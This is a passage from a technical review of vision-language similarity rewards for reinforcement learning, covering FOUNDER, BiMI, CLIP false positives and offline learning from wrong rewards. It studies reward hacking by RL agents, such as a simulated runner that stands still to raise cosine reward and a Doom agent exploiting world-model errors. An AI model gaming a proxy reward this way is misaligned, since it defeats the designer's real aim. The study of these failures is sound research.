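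Further checks suggest that the policy did use the return. An irrelevant sentence about a conference venue lowered the scores on both training and new levels. When the policy was not required to predict the return, it scored 56.3 per cent with the coin moved, whether or not CLIP had been adapted. Kim and colleagues divide the returns by 1,000 before the network receives them, so a single frame barely changes the input, and a network that is not required to predict the return could easily ignore it.

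When the instruction and the object changed to a new target, a blue gem, the policy scored 77.1 per cent with unadapted CLIP, compared with 64.0 per cent for InstructRL. In a harder task, a simulated arm had to pick up a cup from a part of the table where it had never been in the demonstrations. Adapted CLIP raised success on this task from about 20 to 51 per cent, while unadapted CLIP gave no clear benefit over a policy without an instruction.

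### Imitation with a return is not value learning

Kim and colleagues use a fixed dataset, without new trials, to train a policy to predict the expert's action. The CLIP return only helps with this prediction, and the policy is not trained to maximise it. This leaves less room for reward hacking than IQL or TD3+BC does, because training never favours an action for its high score. However, because the policy uses the return to predict actions, CLIP has to run whenever the agent acts, whereas an ordinary offline policy needs the reward only during training.

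Unlike IQL, a return-conditioned policy cannot easily combine the good parts of two recordings. Suppose one recording starts well and ends badly, and another passes through the same middle state and ends well. The policy learns to associate the good start with a low return because the first recording ended badly.

If the recordings vary in quality, return conditioning can still improve on plain imitation. Cui and colleagues showed this with noisy recordings from the simulated kitchen and ZeST rewards computed from internet goal images. A return-conditioned transformer reached 90.8 per cent of the expert's return, while behavioural cloning reached 80.7 per cent, about the average return in the data. Cui and colleagues selected goal images that gave high similarities and did not repeat the test with text.

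## Similarity to a goal state: the simulated runner that stood still

VIP and LIV learn about progress from videos of people, while FOUNDER, the method that Wang and colleagues compared with MineCLIP labels, learns about it from the agent's own recordings, inside a world model. Wang and colleagues trained the agent with two rewards, the cosine similarity to a goal state and an estimate of the steps left to reach that state. With the cosine reward, a simulated runner earned more and more reward as its running got worse, until it barely moved. The agent trained only on a fixed dataset, so it learned to hack the reward without any new trials.

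### Turning an instruction into a goal state

Most of the recordings come from the GenRL benchmark and have no rewards or captions. FOUNDER first trains a world model on them. The model's state z combines a code for the current frame with a memory of earlier steps, whereas GenRL's latent state describes only one frame.

FOUNDER then links InternVideo2 to the world model. For each recorded eight-frame clip, InternVideo2 produces an embedding e, and the world model produces the state z at the clip's last frame. A network Q learns to predict z from e. Part of z is random, so Q predicts a probability distribution over states, and training brings this distribution close to the world model's. A second network learns to recover e from the predicted state, which makes Q less likely to discard information about what happened earlier in the clip.

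For a written instruction, FOUNDER passes the text embedding through GenRL's aligner, to cross the modality gap, and then through Q. This produces a single goal state g, whereas GenRL would produce a sequence of states.

### Estimating the steps that remain

The first reward is the cosine similarity between z and g. The second is −D(z, g), where D is a network that estimates how many steps it takes to get from one state to another, as a fraction of the sequence length T. Two states that lie c steps apart in the same recording contribute the loss

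(D(z_t, z_{t+c}) − c/T)².

Two states zⁱ and zʲ from different recordings contribute

(D(zⁱ, zʲ) − 1)²,

which treats them as being as far apart as possible. If T is 50, for example, two states 10 steps apart have a target of 0.2.

The target of 1 is sometimes wrong, because two recordings may both show a robot running. If half of the pairs that look alike have a target of 0.2 and half have a target of 1, D predicts the average, 0.6. *Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (2026), which plans from offline recordings, also pairs states from different recordings and calls such pairs "heuristic negatives".

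FOUNDER takes this reward from LEXA, an agent that Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues trained online in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021). They point out that the estimate depends on the behaviour in the data. If the recorded agents took detours, D is too high. LEXA keeps retraining D as its policy improves, but FOUNDER has to rely on the original recordings.

### Nineteen tasks

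Wang and colleagues tested both rewards on 19 tasks, again on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 1. They also tried estimated steps in GenRL. The table averages their published scores by type of task. Each published score comes from six training runs.

| Tasks | GenRL, cosine | GenRL, steps | FOUNDER, cosine | FOUNDER, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing (4) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
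| Walking and running (7) | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Flips (3) | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Kitchen (5) | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| All 19 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Replacing cosine similarity with the estimated number of steps to the goal raised FOUNDER's average score from 0.52 to 0.81, and more than 90% of the gain came from walking, running and flips. Walker's score for walking rose from 0.19 to 0.94. In the kitchen, the score for turning on the burner fell from 1.00 to 0.60, while the score for moving the kettle rose from 0.05 to 0.33.

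A single goal state suits turning on a burner better than walking. Once the burner is on, the agent can stay in the goal state and keep collecting the highest reward. A walker passes through any given state only briefly, so a reward based on cosine similarity to one state can favour holding a pose over walking, as a CLIP image reward does for running. Suppose the cosines over one stride are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.65. A robot that holds a pose similar to the goal might get 0.8 at every step.

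Ranking states by the estimated number of steps to the goal can reverse this order. Suppose a robot at rest needs 20 steps to get up to speed and then passes through the goal state every 10 steps. Over the next 50 steps, it reaches the goal state after 20, 30, 40 and 50 steps, an average of 35. A robot already running, five steps short of the goal state, reaches it after 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 steps, an average of 25. D learns something like these averages rather than the shortest time, but it still places the running robot closer to the goal.

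In the LEXA experiments, which used images as goals, the cosine also worked better for still poses. Walker reached 73 per cent of its goal poses with the cosine and 37 per cent with estimated steps. In a kitchen, however, the agent reached only 6 per cent of the goals with the cosine and 38 per cent with estimated steps. Mendonca and colleagues explain that an agent can easily match the robot's own position in the goal image, so a policy trained on the cosine tends to ignore the objects. FOUNDER did much better in the kitchen with the cosine, perhaps because the recordings included agents practising four of the five tasks. The kettle, on which it scored 0.05, was the exception.

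### The runner and the arm

On three tasks (running for Walker and Cheetah, and walking for Stickman), FOUNDER's policy did well early in training with the cosine as its reward. The true return then fell while the proxy return rose. By the end, the robot ran or walked on the spot or crept forward very slowly. With a reward based on estimated steps, the two returns rose together.

The simulators supplied a true reward, so Wang and colleagues could tell that the early policy was better. A designer who had only the cosine similarity would have kept the later policy.

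The arm belonged to a GenRL agent whose task was to turn on the light, but it waved near the switch without operating it. GenRL scored 0.00 on this task, although its reward compares the agent with a whole sequence of target states. An arm near a switch may look much like an arm using it, since the switch takes up little of the picture. FOUNDER scored 1.00 on the same task using cosine similarity to a single goal state.

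### Agreement with the true reward

Wang and colleagues compared the proxy and true rewards directly on episodes recorded while they tested the policies during training. They averaged each reward over each episode and computed the correlation between the averages. They also used the true reward to label episodes as good or bad, and grouped the proxy scores into a high and a low cluster to see which episodes would count as good under the proxy.

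| Measure | FOUNDER, cosine | FOUNDER, steps | WM-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | −0.02 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Precision | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Recall | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

These are averages over seven tasks, five of which involve walking or running and none of which take place in the kitchen. This choice of tasks puts the cosine at a disadvantage, because its precision was zero on all five walking and running tasks, meaning that every episode it counted as good was bad.

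For Walker's standing task, the cosine had a correlation of 0.78 with the true reward, compared with −0.11 for estimated steps. They identified only 2 per cent of the good episodes, but the policy trained on estimated steps stood as well as an expert. Every episode they identified as good was good, and Wang and colleagues argue that this matters more in policy training than finding every good episode.

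### Whether the reward explains the gain

Using estimated steps as the reward did not raise GenRL's average score, which went from 0.60 to 0.59, so the change of reward alone does not explain FOUNDER's result. The single goal state alone does not explain it either, because FOUNDER with the cosine reward scored lower than GenRL. Only the combination did well, and Wang and colleagues credit the design as a whole.

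The average stayed the same, but individual scores changed greatly in both directions. With estimated steps, GenRL's score for the light switch rose from 0.00 to 0.92, while Walker's score for walking fell from 0.95 to 0.42. The walking score may have fallen because GenRL's states describe single frames, from which the estimator could not infer the robot's speed. The comparison therefore changed both the target and the information available to the estimator.

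In a simpler setting, changing the score was enough. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) studied a planner in a toy world of two rooms joined by a door. The planner searched for actions whose predicted outcome had an embedding close to that of a goal image, and it reached 26 per cent of the goals that lay 100 steps away. When Singh replaced the distance between embeddings with an estimate of the number of steps to the goal, the planner reached 98 per cent with the same world model. The estimate was about 24 per cent higher for points on opposite sides of the wall than for points equally far apart with no wall between them, while the squared distance between embeddings was about 4 per cent lower.

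Singh used squared Euclidean distance, but cosine similarity probably has the same weakness. Neither measures whether the agent can get from one state to the other. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compared the two on 421 goals and found that they worked over the same range for four of five encoders.

### Exploiting a fixed dataset

IQL learns only from recorded actions, but FOUNDER's policy tries its own actions in the world model. The policy can therefore find behaviour that gets a mistakenly high reward, even if no recording contains it.

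Such a search can exploit errors in the predicted states and errors in the reward, which *On Training in Imagination* (2026) separates mathematically. The policy that kept the runner still earned a high cosine similarity in the simulator as well as in the world model, so it was exploiting an error in the reward rather than in the predicted states.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that exploited a world model's predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the agent to play the shooting game Doom entirely inside the world model, where it learned to put out the fireballs coming towards it, which the real game does not allow.

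New trials can correct a world model's errors, just as they correct overrated actions. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) found that offline agents, which lack this correction, drift further from good behaviour as training continues. Levine and colleagues describe two common precautions. One is to estimate the model's uncertainty and steer the policy away from uncertain predictions. The other is to simulate only short stretches from recorded states, so errors have less time to build up.

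Wang and colleagues did not penalise unreliable predictions in FOUNDER or the methods they compared it with. Such a penalty, a form of pessimism, protects against errors in states that the data cover poorly. It might have prevented some failures, but probably not a Walker that stands still. The Walker recordings include 500,000 observations from an agent learning to stand, so the world model should predict standing reliably.

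Better predictions cannot remove the risk entirely either. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that earns more reward in the real environment. It proves that, when the set of possible policies is large enough, essentially every model that does not rank all policies correctly is exploitable. The proof shows that a misranked pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large.

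Prediction errors can also make the estimated steps less accurate. FOUNDER trains D on states encoded from real recordings but applies it to predicted states. Singh found that this made little difference when the world model was accurate. With a less accurate model, the estimator's average error rose from 10.4 to 18.0 steps when it scored predicted states. Training the estimator on predicted states as well reduced the error, but the planner still reached only 34 per cent of distant goals, compared with 70 per cent with a simpler score based on the agent's position.

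A policy can also use estimated steps without acting in a world model. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) compares how much each recorded stretch of k steps reduces the estimated distance to the goal with k itself. The policy learns more from the stretches that made the most progress. The basic method learns only from recorded actions, so there are no predicted states for the policy to exploit. An optional addition uses the estimate to score the predicted results of the policy's own actions, which brings back that risk.

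## False positives in Crafter, Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid

A task with many steps allows more false positives, because an agent can skip a step or do things in the wrong order and still produce images that match the instruction. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents on such tasks in three games, adding a similarity reward to each game's own rare reward for success. These agents consistently did worse than agents whose only extra reward was for novelty, which doesn't depend on the instructions.

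### Three games and a list of instructions

All training was online and used PPO for a million frames. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player climbs ladders and ropes, avoids enemies and collects keys. Huang and colleagues wrote 97 instructions for it, beginning with "climb down the middle ladder". In Minigrid, a world of simple shapes, the agent had to touch at least three objects in a set order across nine rooms. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the instructions led towards mining a diamond.

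The experiments used two reward designs from earlier work. Pixl2R scores only the latest frame, while ELLM- scores several recent frames. Both used CLIP, fine-tuned on pairs of expert-play clips and instructions, with about 80,000 pairs for Minigrid and Crafter and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. Earlier successes with such rewards had come in easier settings, such as single sub-tasks of Montezuma's Revenge.

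The agent works through the instructions one at a time. At every step, its reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its recent frames and the current instruction. Once these rewards add up to 2.0, the agent moves on to the next instruction, whether or not it has carried out the current one. If unrelated frames scored 0.25 each, eight of them would be enough.

### Similar words and missing steps

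Huang and colleagues attribute the false positives to two faults of cosine similarity. One, which they call state entanglement, is that instructions with similar wording get similar embeddings even if they lead to different outcomes. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share all but one word, so an agent that takes the wrong pill may earn nearly the full reward.

The other fault, composition insensitivity, affects instructions with several parts. Given "tidy the room before leaving", an agent may be rewarded for leaving without tidying, or for leaving first and tidying later. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents tended to collect reward for the easy part of an instruction, such as moving in the right direction, and did not learn the well-timed jump the task required.

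To test for these faults, they altered matching pairs of clips and instructions. A good reward model should respond as follows:

| Alteration | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Play the clip backwards | Lower score for most actions |
| Add "do not" to the instruction | Lower score |
| Reword the instruction | Same score |
| Join two clips and their two instructions, then swap the order of the clips or of the instructions | Lower score if the order matters |
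| Join two clips and their two instructions, then remove the second clip | Lower score |
| Join two clips and their two instructions, then remove the second instruction | Debatable |

The last case is debatable because the agent did carry out the remaining instruction before doing something else. Huang and colleagues report that altered pairs still scored highly in all three games, even though fine-tuning had included similar altered pairs as examples of mismatches. They present the scores as charts without listing the values.

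On ordinary test pairs, the same models looked much better:

| Game | Precision, one frame | Recall, one frame | Precision, several frames | Recall, several frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Minigrid | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

These figures may be too favourable. The published F1 score for Crafter with one frame is 0.76, but the precision and recall in the table would give an F1 of 0.98. Perhaps the columns use different averages. X-CLIP, a video-text model, reached a precision of only about 0.2 in Crafter and Minigrid, possibly because the games' graphics look so unlike real video.

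Even a reward model with a precision of 0.98 on the test pairs gave false positives during training. The test pairs resembled the expert play used for fine-tuning, but an agent in training gets into situations that an expert avoids. In Montezuma's Revenge, the original reward models often rewarded the agent for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, there were also many false negatives, where the agent reached the right place but got no reward.

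### Word order, negation and position in CLIP-type encoders

CLIP-type encoders make related errors on ordinary photographs. Each example in the Winoground benchmark has two images and two captions that contain the same words in different orders. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that CLIP-type models match the captions to the images only slightly better than chance, and lists failures on spatial relations, negation and counting.

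The text encoder causes part of the trouble with spatial relations. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) describes an experiment that changed one word in a caption and tested how well the new word could be identified from the caption's embedding, with a count of the caption's words as the baseline. CLIP's embedding kept 94 per cent of the baseline's above-chance accuracy for colours but only 19 per cent for spatial relations. When two captions used the same words but swapped their roles, a classifier told their embeddings apart 57.4 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. In another test, an image's embedding was more similar to the original caption's than to that of a caption with an altered spatial relation in only 34 per cent of cases. A similarity reward with this flaw would often be higher for the wrong arrangement.

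NegBench, introduced in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), is the standard test for negation. It includes searches for images that contain one thing but not another, and multiple-choice questions whose answers differ only in what they affirm or deny. *HANCLIP* (2026) describes many modern models as near chance on the multiple-choice questions. With its method, the strongest model's first image was correct in 46.29 per cent of searches, up from 43.75 per cent.

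Search results can also make a model look better at negation than it is, because it may find the right picture from the other words in the query. Using a stricter evaluation, *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that most CLIP variants trained for negation were only marginally better than the original. The exception was NegCLIP, whose training data also contrasted "A left of B" with "B left of A", and a child kissing an old person with the reverse.

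Targeted changes have helped more with word order and relations. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports gains over CLIP of 21.9 per cent on a test of word order and 14.4 per cent on a test of relations. *DisCoCLIP* (2025) keeps CLIP's image encoder but replaces the text encoder with one that follows the grammar of the sentence. It scored 93.7 per cent on a new test that swaps subject and object, which suggests that the image embeddings contain information the usual text encoder does not use. Spatial relations are still an open problem, and *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) is a recent attempt to diagnose and fix the failure.

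The improvements so far come mainly from training against a particular fault, so a newer general encoder may still have it. An encoder can also be too sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) documents vision-language reward models that give the same behaviour contradictory rewards when the goal is paraphrased.

### Simulating the errors

Fine-tuned encoders produce both false positives and false negatives. To separate the effects of the two, Huang and colleagues computed an instruction reward from the agent's true position in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, then deliberately added errors. Their novelty reward was random network distillation (RND), which is higher for observations that a network cannot yet predict well. They measured learning speed as the area under the curve of total reward during training, averaged over five runs.

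| Novelty reward | Instruction reward | Learning speed | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | – | 0% |
| Yes | None | 0.550 | 100% |
| No | Correct | 0.287 | 100% |
| Yes | Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
| Yes | Small extra reward near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Yes | Correct places in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

A small reward for coming near a target drew agents into dead ends, including falls from cliffs. Ignoring the order of the instructions did even more damage, because agents fixated on the final one, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key.

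Huang and colleagues regard the agent with only the novelty reward as the extreme case of false negatives, since it gets no reward when it follows an instruction. They conclude that false positives are worse, because this agent did better than both agents with false positives. But the agent with neither reward also gets nothing for following instructions, and it never reached the exit. The false negatives were harmless only because the novelty reward could guide the agent without instructions.

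In another simulation, Huang and colleagues either removed the reward from a given percentage of the correct places, or kept every correct reward and added a one-off reward of 0.1 in places covering the same percentage of the map. The added rewards did more harm, but there were also more of them than removed rewards, because a map has far more places than subgoals. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that games with such rare rewards may exaggerate the harm, and that rewarding half-finished sequences could help exploration in some tasks.

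### The case against overestimates

In their theoretical argument, the similarity reward is an estimate h(s) of V*(s), the return that the best policy would get from state s. If the game gives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before, V*(s) is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps left. An agent that gets a similarity reward without completing an instruction still has to go back and complete it. The goal is therefore further away than h(s) implies, so h(s) is too high.

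They then use an existing result that divides a policy's shortfall into two parts. Regret comes from imperfect training, and bias comes from training on h in addition to the true reward. The limit on the bias depends on two sums:

- how far h lies below V* along the best policy's path
- how far h lies above the best value attainable with the altered reward, along the learned policy's path.

Underestimates can add only a limited amount of bias, because the best policy's path does not depend on what the agent has learned. The learned policy's path does, so an overestimate can pull the policy towards states where h is too high, and where it may encounter more overestimates. Huang and colleagues conclude that the bias has a fixed limit with false negatives but not with false positives.

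Several of the assumptions are doubtful. One is that every successful route passes through the steps in the instructions. In the paper's own simulation, the agent trained on novelty alone found a shorter route by jumping straight to a rope instead of taking the ladder and conveyor belt in the instructions. This is why agents learned more slowly from correct instruction rewards alone than from novelty alone.

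The argument also compares h with V* as if they were on the same scale. At γ = 0.99, a state 300 steps from the goal has a V* of about 0.05. A cosine of 0.25 in that state overestimates V* even if the agent has followed the instruction perfectly, so the theory does not separate false positives from correct rewards unless the designer rescales the cosines.

False negatives can also break the proof's condition, which is that h(s) must not exceed the immediate reward plus γ times the estimate for the best next state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and two successive states have the correct estimates 0.81 and 0.9. If a false negative lowers the later estimate to 0, the earlier one exceeds its permitted value, 0.9 × 0 = 0, although neither estimate is above V*. The harm from overestimates is limited because a cosine cannot exceed 1, but at γ = 0.99 the limit on the second sum is 100, which is too high to be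 useful.

The feedback loop is a stronger argument than the proof. An online agent returns to states with rewards that are too high and gathers more experience of them, whereas a missed reward gives it no reason to return. FOUNDER's results also fit the claim that false positives do more harm than missed rewards, since its better reward identified only about half of the good episodes but produced no false positives. In offline learning the dataset is fixed, so a policy cannot collect new false positives unless it trains in a world model, and pessimism may limit the damage further. However, the false positives already in the data still raise the values of the states that lead to them.

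### BiMI

Huang and colleagues designed BiMI, short for binary mutual information, to reduce false positives at the cost of some false negatives. The binary part replaces the cosine c with

r = 1 if c ≥ q, and 0 otherwise.

The agent receives this reward once per instruction and then moves on to the next instruction. The threshold q comes from the cosine similarities between instructions and clips known to match them.

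The other part reduces the reward for instructions that the model recognises suspiciously often. It starts from the mutual information between the agent's behaviour τ and the instruction l, which is the average of

log p(l | τ) − log p(l).

Here p(l | τ) is the similarity score, treated as a probability, and p(l) is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the score passed the threshold. For stability, they drop the logarithms and combine the two parts:

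r = max(1[c ≥ q] − p(l), 0),

where 1[c ≥ q] is the binary reward. If "climb up the left ladder" passed at 2 per cent of steps, the next pass earns 0.98. If it passed at 60 per cent, because the model also accepts unrelated behaviour, the next pass earns only 0.4. MineCLIP's reward also subtracts a baseline, but that baseline is a fixed 1/N. BiMI shrinks a frequent false positive without removing it, and it shrinks frequent real successes just as much.

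The scores below are geometric means of the sub-task success rates, so a sub-task that nearly always fails lowers the score sharply. Each cell lists the score for the one-frame design first, then the score for the design with several frames. These experiments used a different novelty reward, DEIR.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.142 / 0.150 | 12.4 / 19.4 | 9.40 / 10.8 |
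| Binary | 0.137 / 0.151 | 31.2 / 29.7 | 10.7 / 11.1 |
| BiMI | 0.162 / 0.156 | 37.5 / 33.6 | 7.95 / 9.42 |
| Cosine and novelty | 0.176 / 0.178 | 17.3 / 30.9 | 10.4 / 11.8 |
| BiMI and novelty | 0.267 / 0.279 | 57.7 / 56.2 | 11.0 / 13.1 |

Huang and colleagues credit the binary reward with an average improvement of 36.5 per cent. Nearly all of it comes from Minigrid, and the average over the other two games is under 4 per cent. This fits their explanation, since precision was lowest in Minigrid, so there were more errors for a threshold to remove there.

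They report that outside Crafter, the mutual-information term added a further 23 per cent of the original cosine agents' scores. The gain over the binary reward itself averages about 14 per cent. In Crafter the term lowered both scores, perhaps because a survival game requires players to repeat the same useful actions. The fixed list of instructions also suited Crafter poorly because it did not cover what to do when a zombie attacks.

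BiMI worked best when combined with a novelty reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, its rewards were now concentrated at important places, with very little for falling off cliffs, and the agent picked up the first room's key more often. The novelty reward encouraged exploration between these places. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the threshold, because BiMI also changed the rule for moving to the next instruction so that agents could no longer advance by accumulating small cosine similarities.

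### A strict threshold when successes are rare

A designer can apply BiMI to a fixed dataset by setting p(l) to the share of recorded steps that pass the threshold. For a single instruction, p(l) is then constant, so the mutual-information term only rescales the binary reward and cannot change which policy is best. The term matters only when there are several instructions, because it gives them different weights. The dataset must also record which instruction is active at each step, since the same image gets a reward only while its instruction is active.

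The published procedure does not make clear how strict the threshold is. It sets q at the 90th percentile of the scores of matching pairs, which only about a tenth of those pairs would reach. However, Huang and colleagues say the threshold should recognise at least 90 per cent of matching pairs, which is consistent with their measured recall of about 0.95 or more. Setting q at the 10th percentile would recognise about 90 per cent of them.

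Precision is much lower on a dataset where successes are rare than on a test set that is half successes. If a lenient threshold passes 97 per cent of successes and 2 per cent of failures, its precision on the test set would be 98 per cent. On a dataset of 1,000 recordings with 10 successes, it would pass about 10 successes and 20 failures, so its precision would be about a third.

Raising the threshold until only 10 per cent of successes and 0.2 per cent of failures pass would leave one success and two failures. Precision would be no better, and nine of the ten successful recordings would lose their reward. IQL could still connect other recordings to the remaining success if they pass through the same states, but if that recording were also rejected, only false rewards would remain. A stricter threshold is useful only if it removes a larger share of failures than of successes, and ten successes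 give a designer little data for checking this. It may be safer to keep the lenient threshold and watch the 30 recordings that pass.

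## Offline learning from deliberately wrong rewards

An offline agent can learn a task well from rewards that contain no information about the task, so a good policy is weak evidence that the similarity reward used to train it was accurate. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, most of them on deliberately wrong rewards.

### Zero, random and negated rewards

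They started from datasets with correct rewards and made three altered copies of each. One copy had a reward of zero at every step, another had random rewards between 0 and 1, and the third had the true rewards with their signs reversed.

The experiments used IQL, CQL, ATAC, PSPI and the Decision Transformer, but not TD3+BC. CQL lowers the estimated values of actions that are not in the dataset. ATAC and PSPI are more thoroughly pessimistic, because they train the critic to give the policy low values while still fitting the recorded transitions. The Decision Transformer is a return-conditioned policy, like the one that learned CoinRun from demonstrations, and has no built-in pessimism.

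The first 15 datasets come from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark on which a random agent scores about 0 and an expert about 100. They record the movements of three simulated bodies, including the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. "Medium" datasets come from a partly trained agent, and "medium-replay" datasets contain everything an agent experienced while reaching that level. "Medium-expert" datasets mix partly trained and expert behaviour.

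Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls. Li and colleagues deleted these final transitions from the copies of the dataset with wrong rewards, so the table also shows results for the true reward with the same transitions deleted. HalfCheetah's episodes never end early.

| Recordings and algorithm | True | True, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
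| Hopper medium, IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Hopper medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay, IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah expert, ATAC | 94.0 | – | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| HalfCheetah expert, IQL | 96.8 | – | 92.9 | 92.9 | 89.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, ATAC | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, IQL | 94.8 | – | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |

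On Hopper's medium recordings, ATAC scored higher with every wrong reward than with the true one. IQL scored between 53 and 63 with the wrong rewards and 57 with the true reward. On HalfCheetah's expert recordings, both algorithms came close to expert level with every reward.

The effect does not hold on the other two datasets. ATAC lost between 24 and 53 points on Hopper's medium-replay recordings. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert recordings it scored below 47, compared with 67.9 for behavioural cloning. IQL's collapse on the medium-replay recordings has a different cause, since IQL scored only 6.1 even with the true reward once the falls were removed. Li and colleagues suspect that its value estimates become unstable when no transition is terminal.

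Li and colleagues also used the true reward for tuning. For each dataset and kind of reward, they tried up to four settings for the degree of pessimism and kept the one with the best true score, which a designer without a true reward cannot do.

The other 15 datasets come from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each holds 110 recordings, ten from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with random noise added to its actions. ATAC inserted a peg in 82 per cent of trials with the true reward and in 83 to 92 per cent with the wrong ones, compared with 58 per cent for behavioural cloning. IQL inserted it in 60 per cent of trials with the true reward and 61 per cent with zeros, but in 34 per cent with random rewards and 11 per cent with negated ones. ATAC's success rate at opening a drawer fell from 72 per cent with the true reward to 35 per cent with zeros. CQL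 opened a door in 82 per cent of trials with the true reward and in at most 12 per cent with the wrong ones, while the Decision Transformer opened it every time with all four rewards.

These recordings still contained a clue to the task, because Li and colleagues had changed the simulator so that success ended an episode and set a terminal flag, while failures ran on to 500 steps. In the original simulator every episode lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues would not generally expect the effect there. Unlabelled robot video may have no such flags.

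### Why a wrong reward can work

Li and colleagues explain the effect with an agent in a five-by-five grid that contains lava and a key. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action, and an episode lasts 20 steps. In 100 of the 500 recorded episodes, the agent takes the best route to the key and stays there. In the other 400, it walks into the lava, and the recording stops there.

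Behavioural cloning copied the more common route, which leads into the lava, and got a return of −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm that works backwards from the last step, gives a very low value to anything the data do not cover. It reached the key with all four kinds of reward and got the best possible return, 0.92.

Suppose PEVI assigns a value of −10 to everything beyond the data. With negated rewards, walking into the lava earns about 1, but the recording stops there, so the rest of the episode counts as −10 and the total is about −9. The route to the key earns −0.92 and avoids the −10 because its recordings continue to the last step. PEVI therefore learns to go to the key, although walking into the lava earns a higher reward.

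Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. A pessimistic agent prefers behaviour that it can keep up without leaving the data. Behavioural cloning lacks this preference because it copies one action at a time, regardless of where a recording ends. A pessimistic agent can learn the task even when most of the recordings are failures, as they are in the grid, provided that doing the task is the only way to stay within the data for a whole episode.

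Falling in Hopper has the same effect as the lava. In the medium dataset, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length, and the average episode lasts 457 steps. ATAC trained on zero rewards kept Hopper upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed. IQL trained on zero rewards kept it upright for 539 steps, about the same as behavioural cloning at 541, as expected when every advantage is zero.

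### The theorem and positive data bias

Li and colleagues prove that a policy trained on a wrong reward will be nearly as good as the best policy, and will rarely leave the data, under these conditions:

- The data include every state and action that the best policy would visit.
- The dataset is large enough.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough.
- The data have a strong positive bias for the reward in question.

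"Pessimistic enough" means that the policy would still do well if every unrecorded action carried a heavy penalty. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms can meet this condition, but they have no such proof for IQL or CQL. The theorem also assumes that training finds a policy that stays within the data.

Positive data bias measures how little harm a wrong reward can do to policies that stay within the data. Some of these policies earn nearly the highest wrong reward, and ε is the amount by which the worst of them falls short of the best policy's true return. The bias is 1/ε, so it is infinite if none of them falls short.

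Recordings of an optimal policy have an infinite bias for any reward, because the only way to stay within the recorded data is to act optimally. An expert that occasionally takes a bad action at random can remove this bias, because the data then includes bad actions. Recordings also have a positive bias if the longer ones show better behaviour, as Hopper's medium recordings do.

To estimate the bias, Li and colleagues divide the best known return by the gap between that return and the worst result from the three wrong rewards. With 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give an estimate of about 12 for Hopper's medium recordings (100 ÷ (100 − 91.5)) and about 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert recordings (100 ÷ (100 − 41)).

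### Broad data and data with the wrong bias

HalfCheetah's medium-expert recordings all last 1,000 steps, and their scores range from 0 to nearly 100. An agent can stay within the data by imitating any of them, so the result depends on the reward. Hopper's medium-replay recordings come from many versions of a learning agent, so an agent trained on them has a similar choice of behavior to imitate.

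Mazzaglia and colleagues trained GenRL on different parts of the Walker recordings. The complete dataset produced the best policies, and the undirected exploration data alone produced the second best. Broader data let an agent learn more tasks but protect less against errors in the similarity reward.

Data can also be biased against the designer's aim. Suppose the instruction is to lie down, but every recording stops when the robot falls. A correct reward would be high for lying on the floor, but no recording shows what happens after a fall, so a pessimistic agent avoids the floor. The theorem does not apply, because the data leave out states that the best policy would visit. Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward will not produce the right behaviour from data like these. They add that new rewards cannot easily correct racial or gender bias in recorded decisions. This suggests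 that rewording the instruction for a similarity reward would not help.

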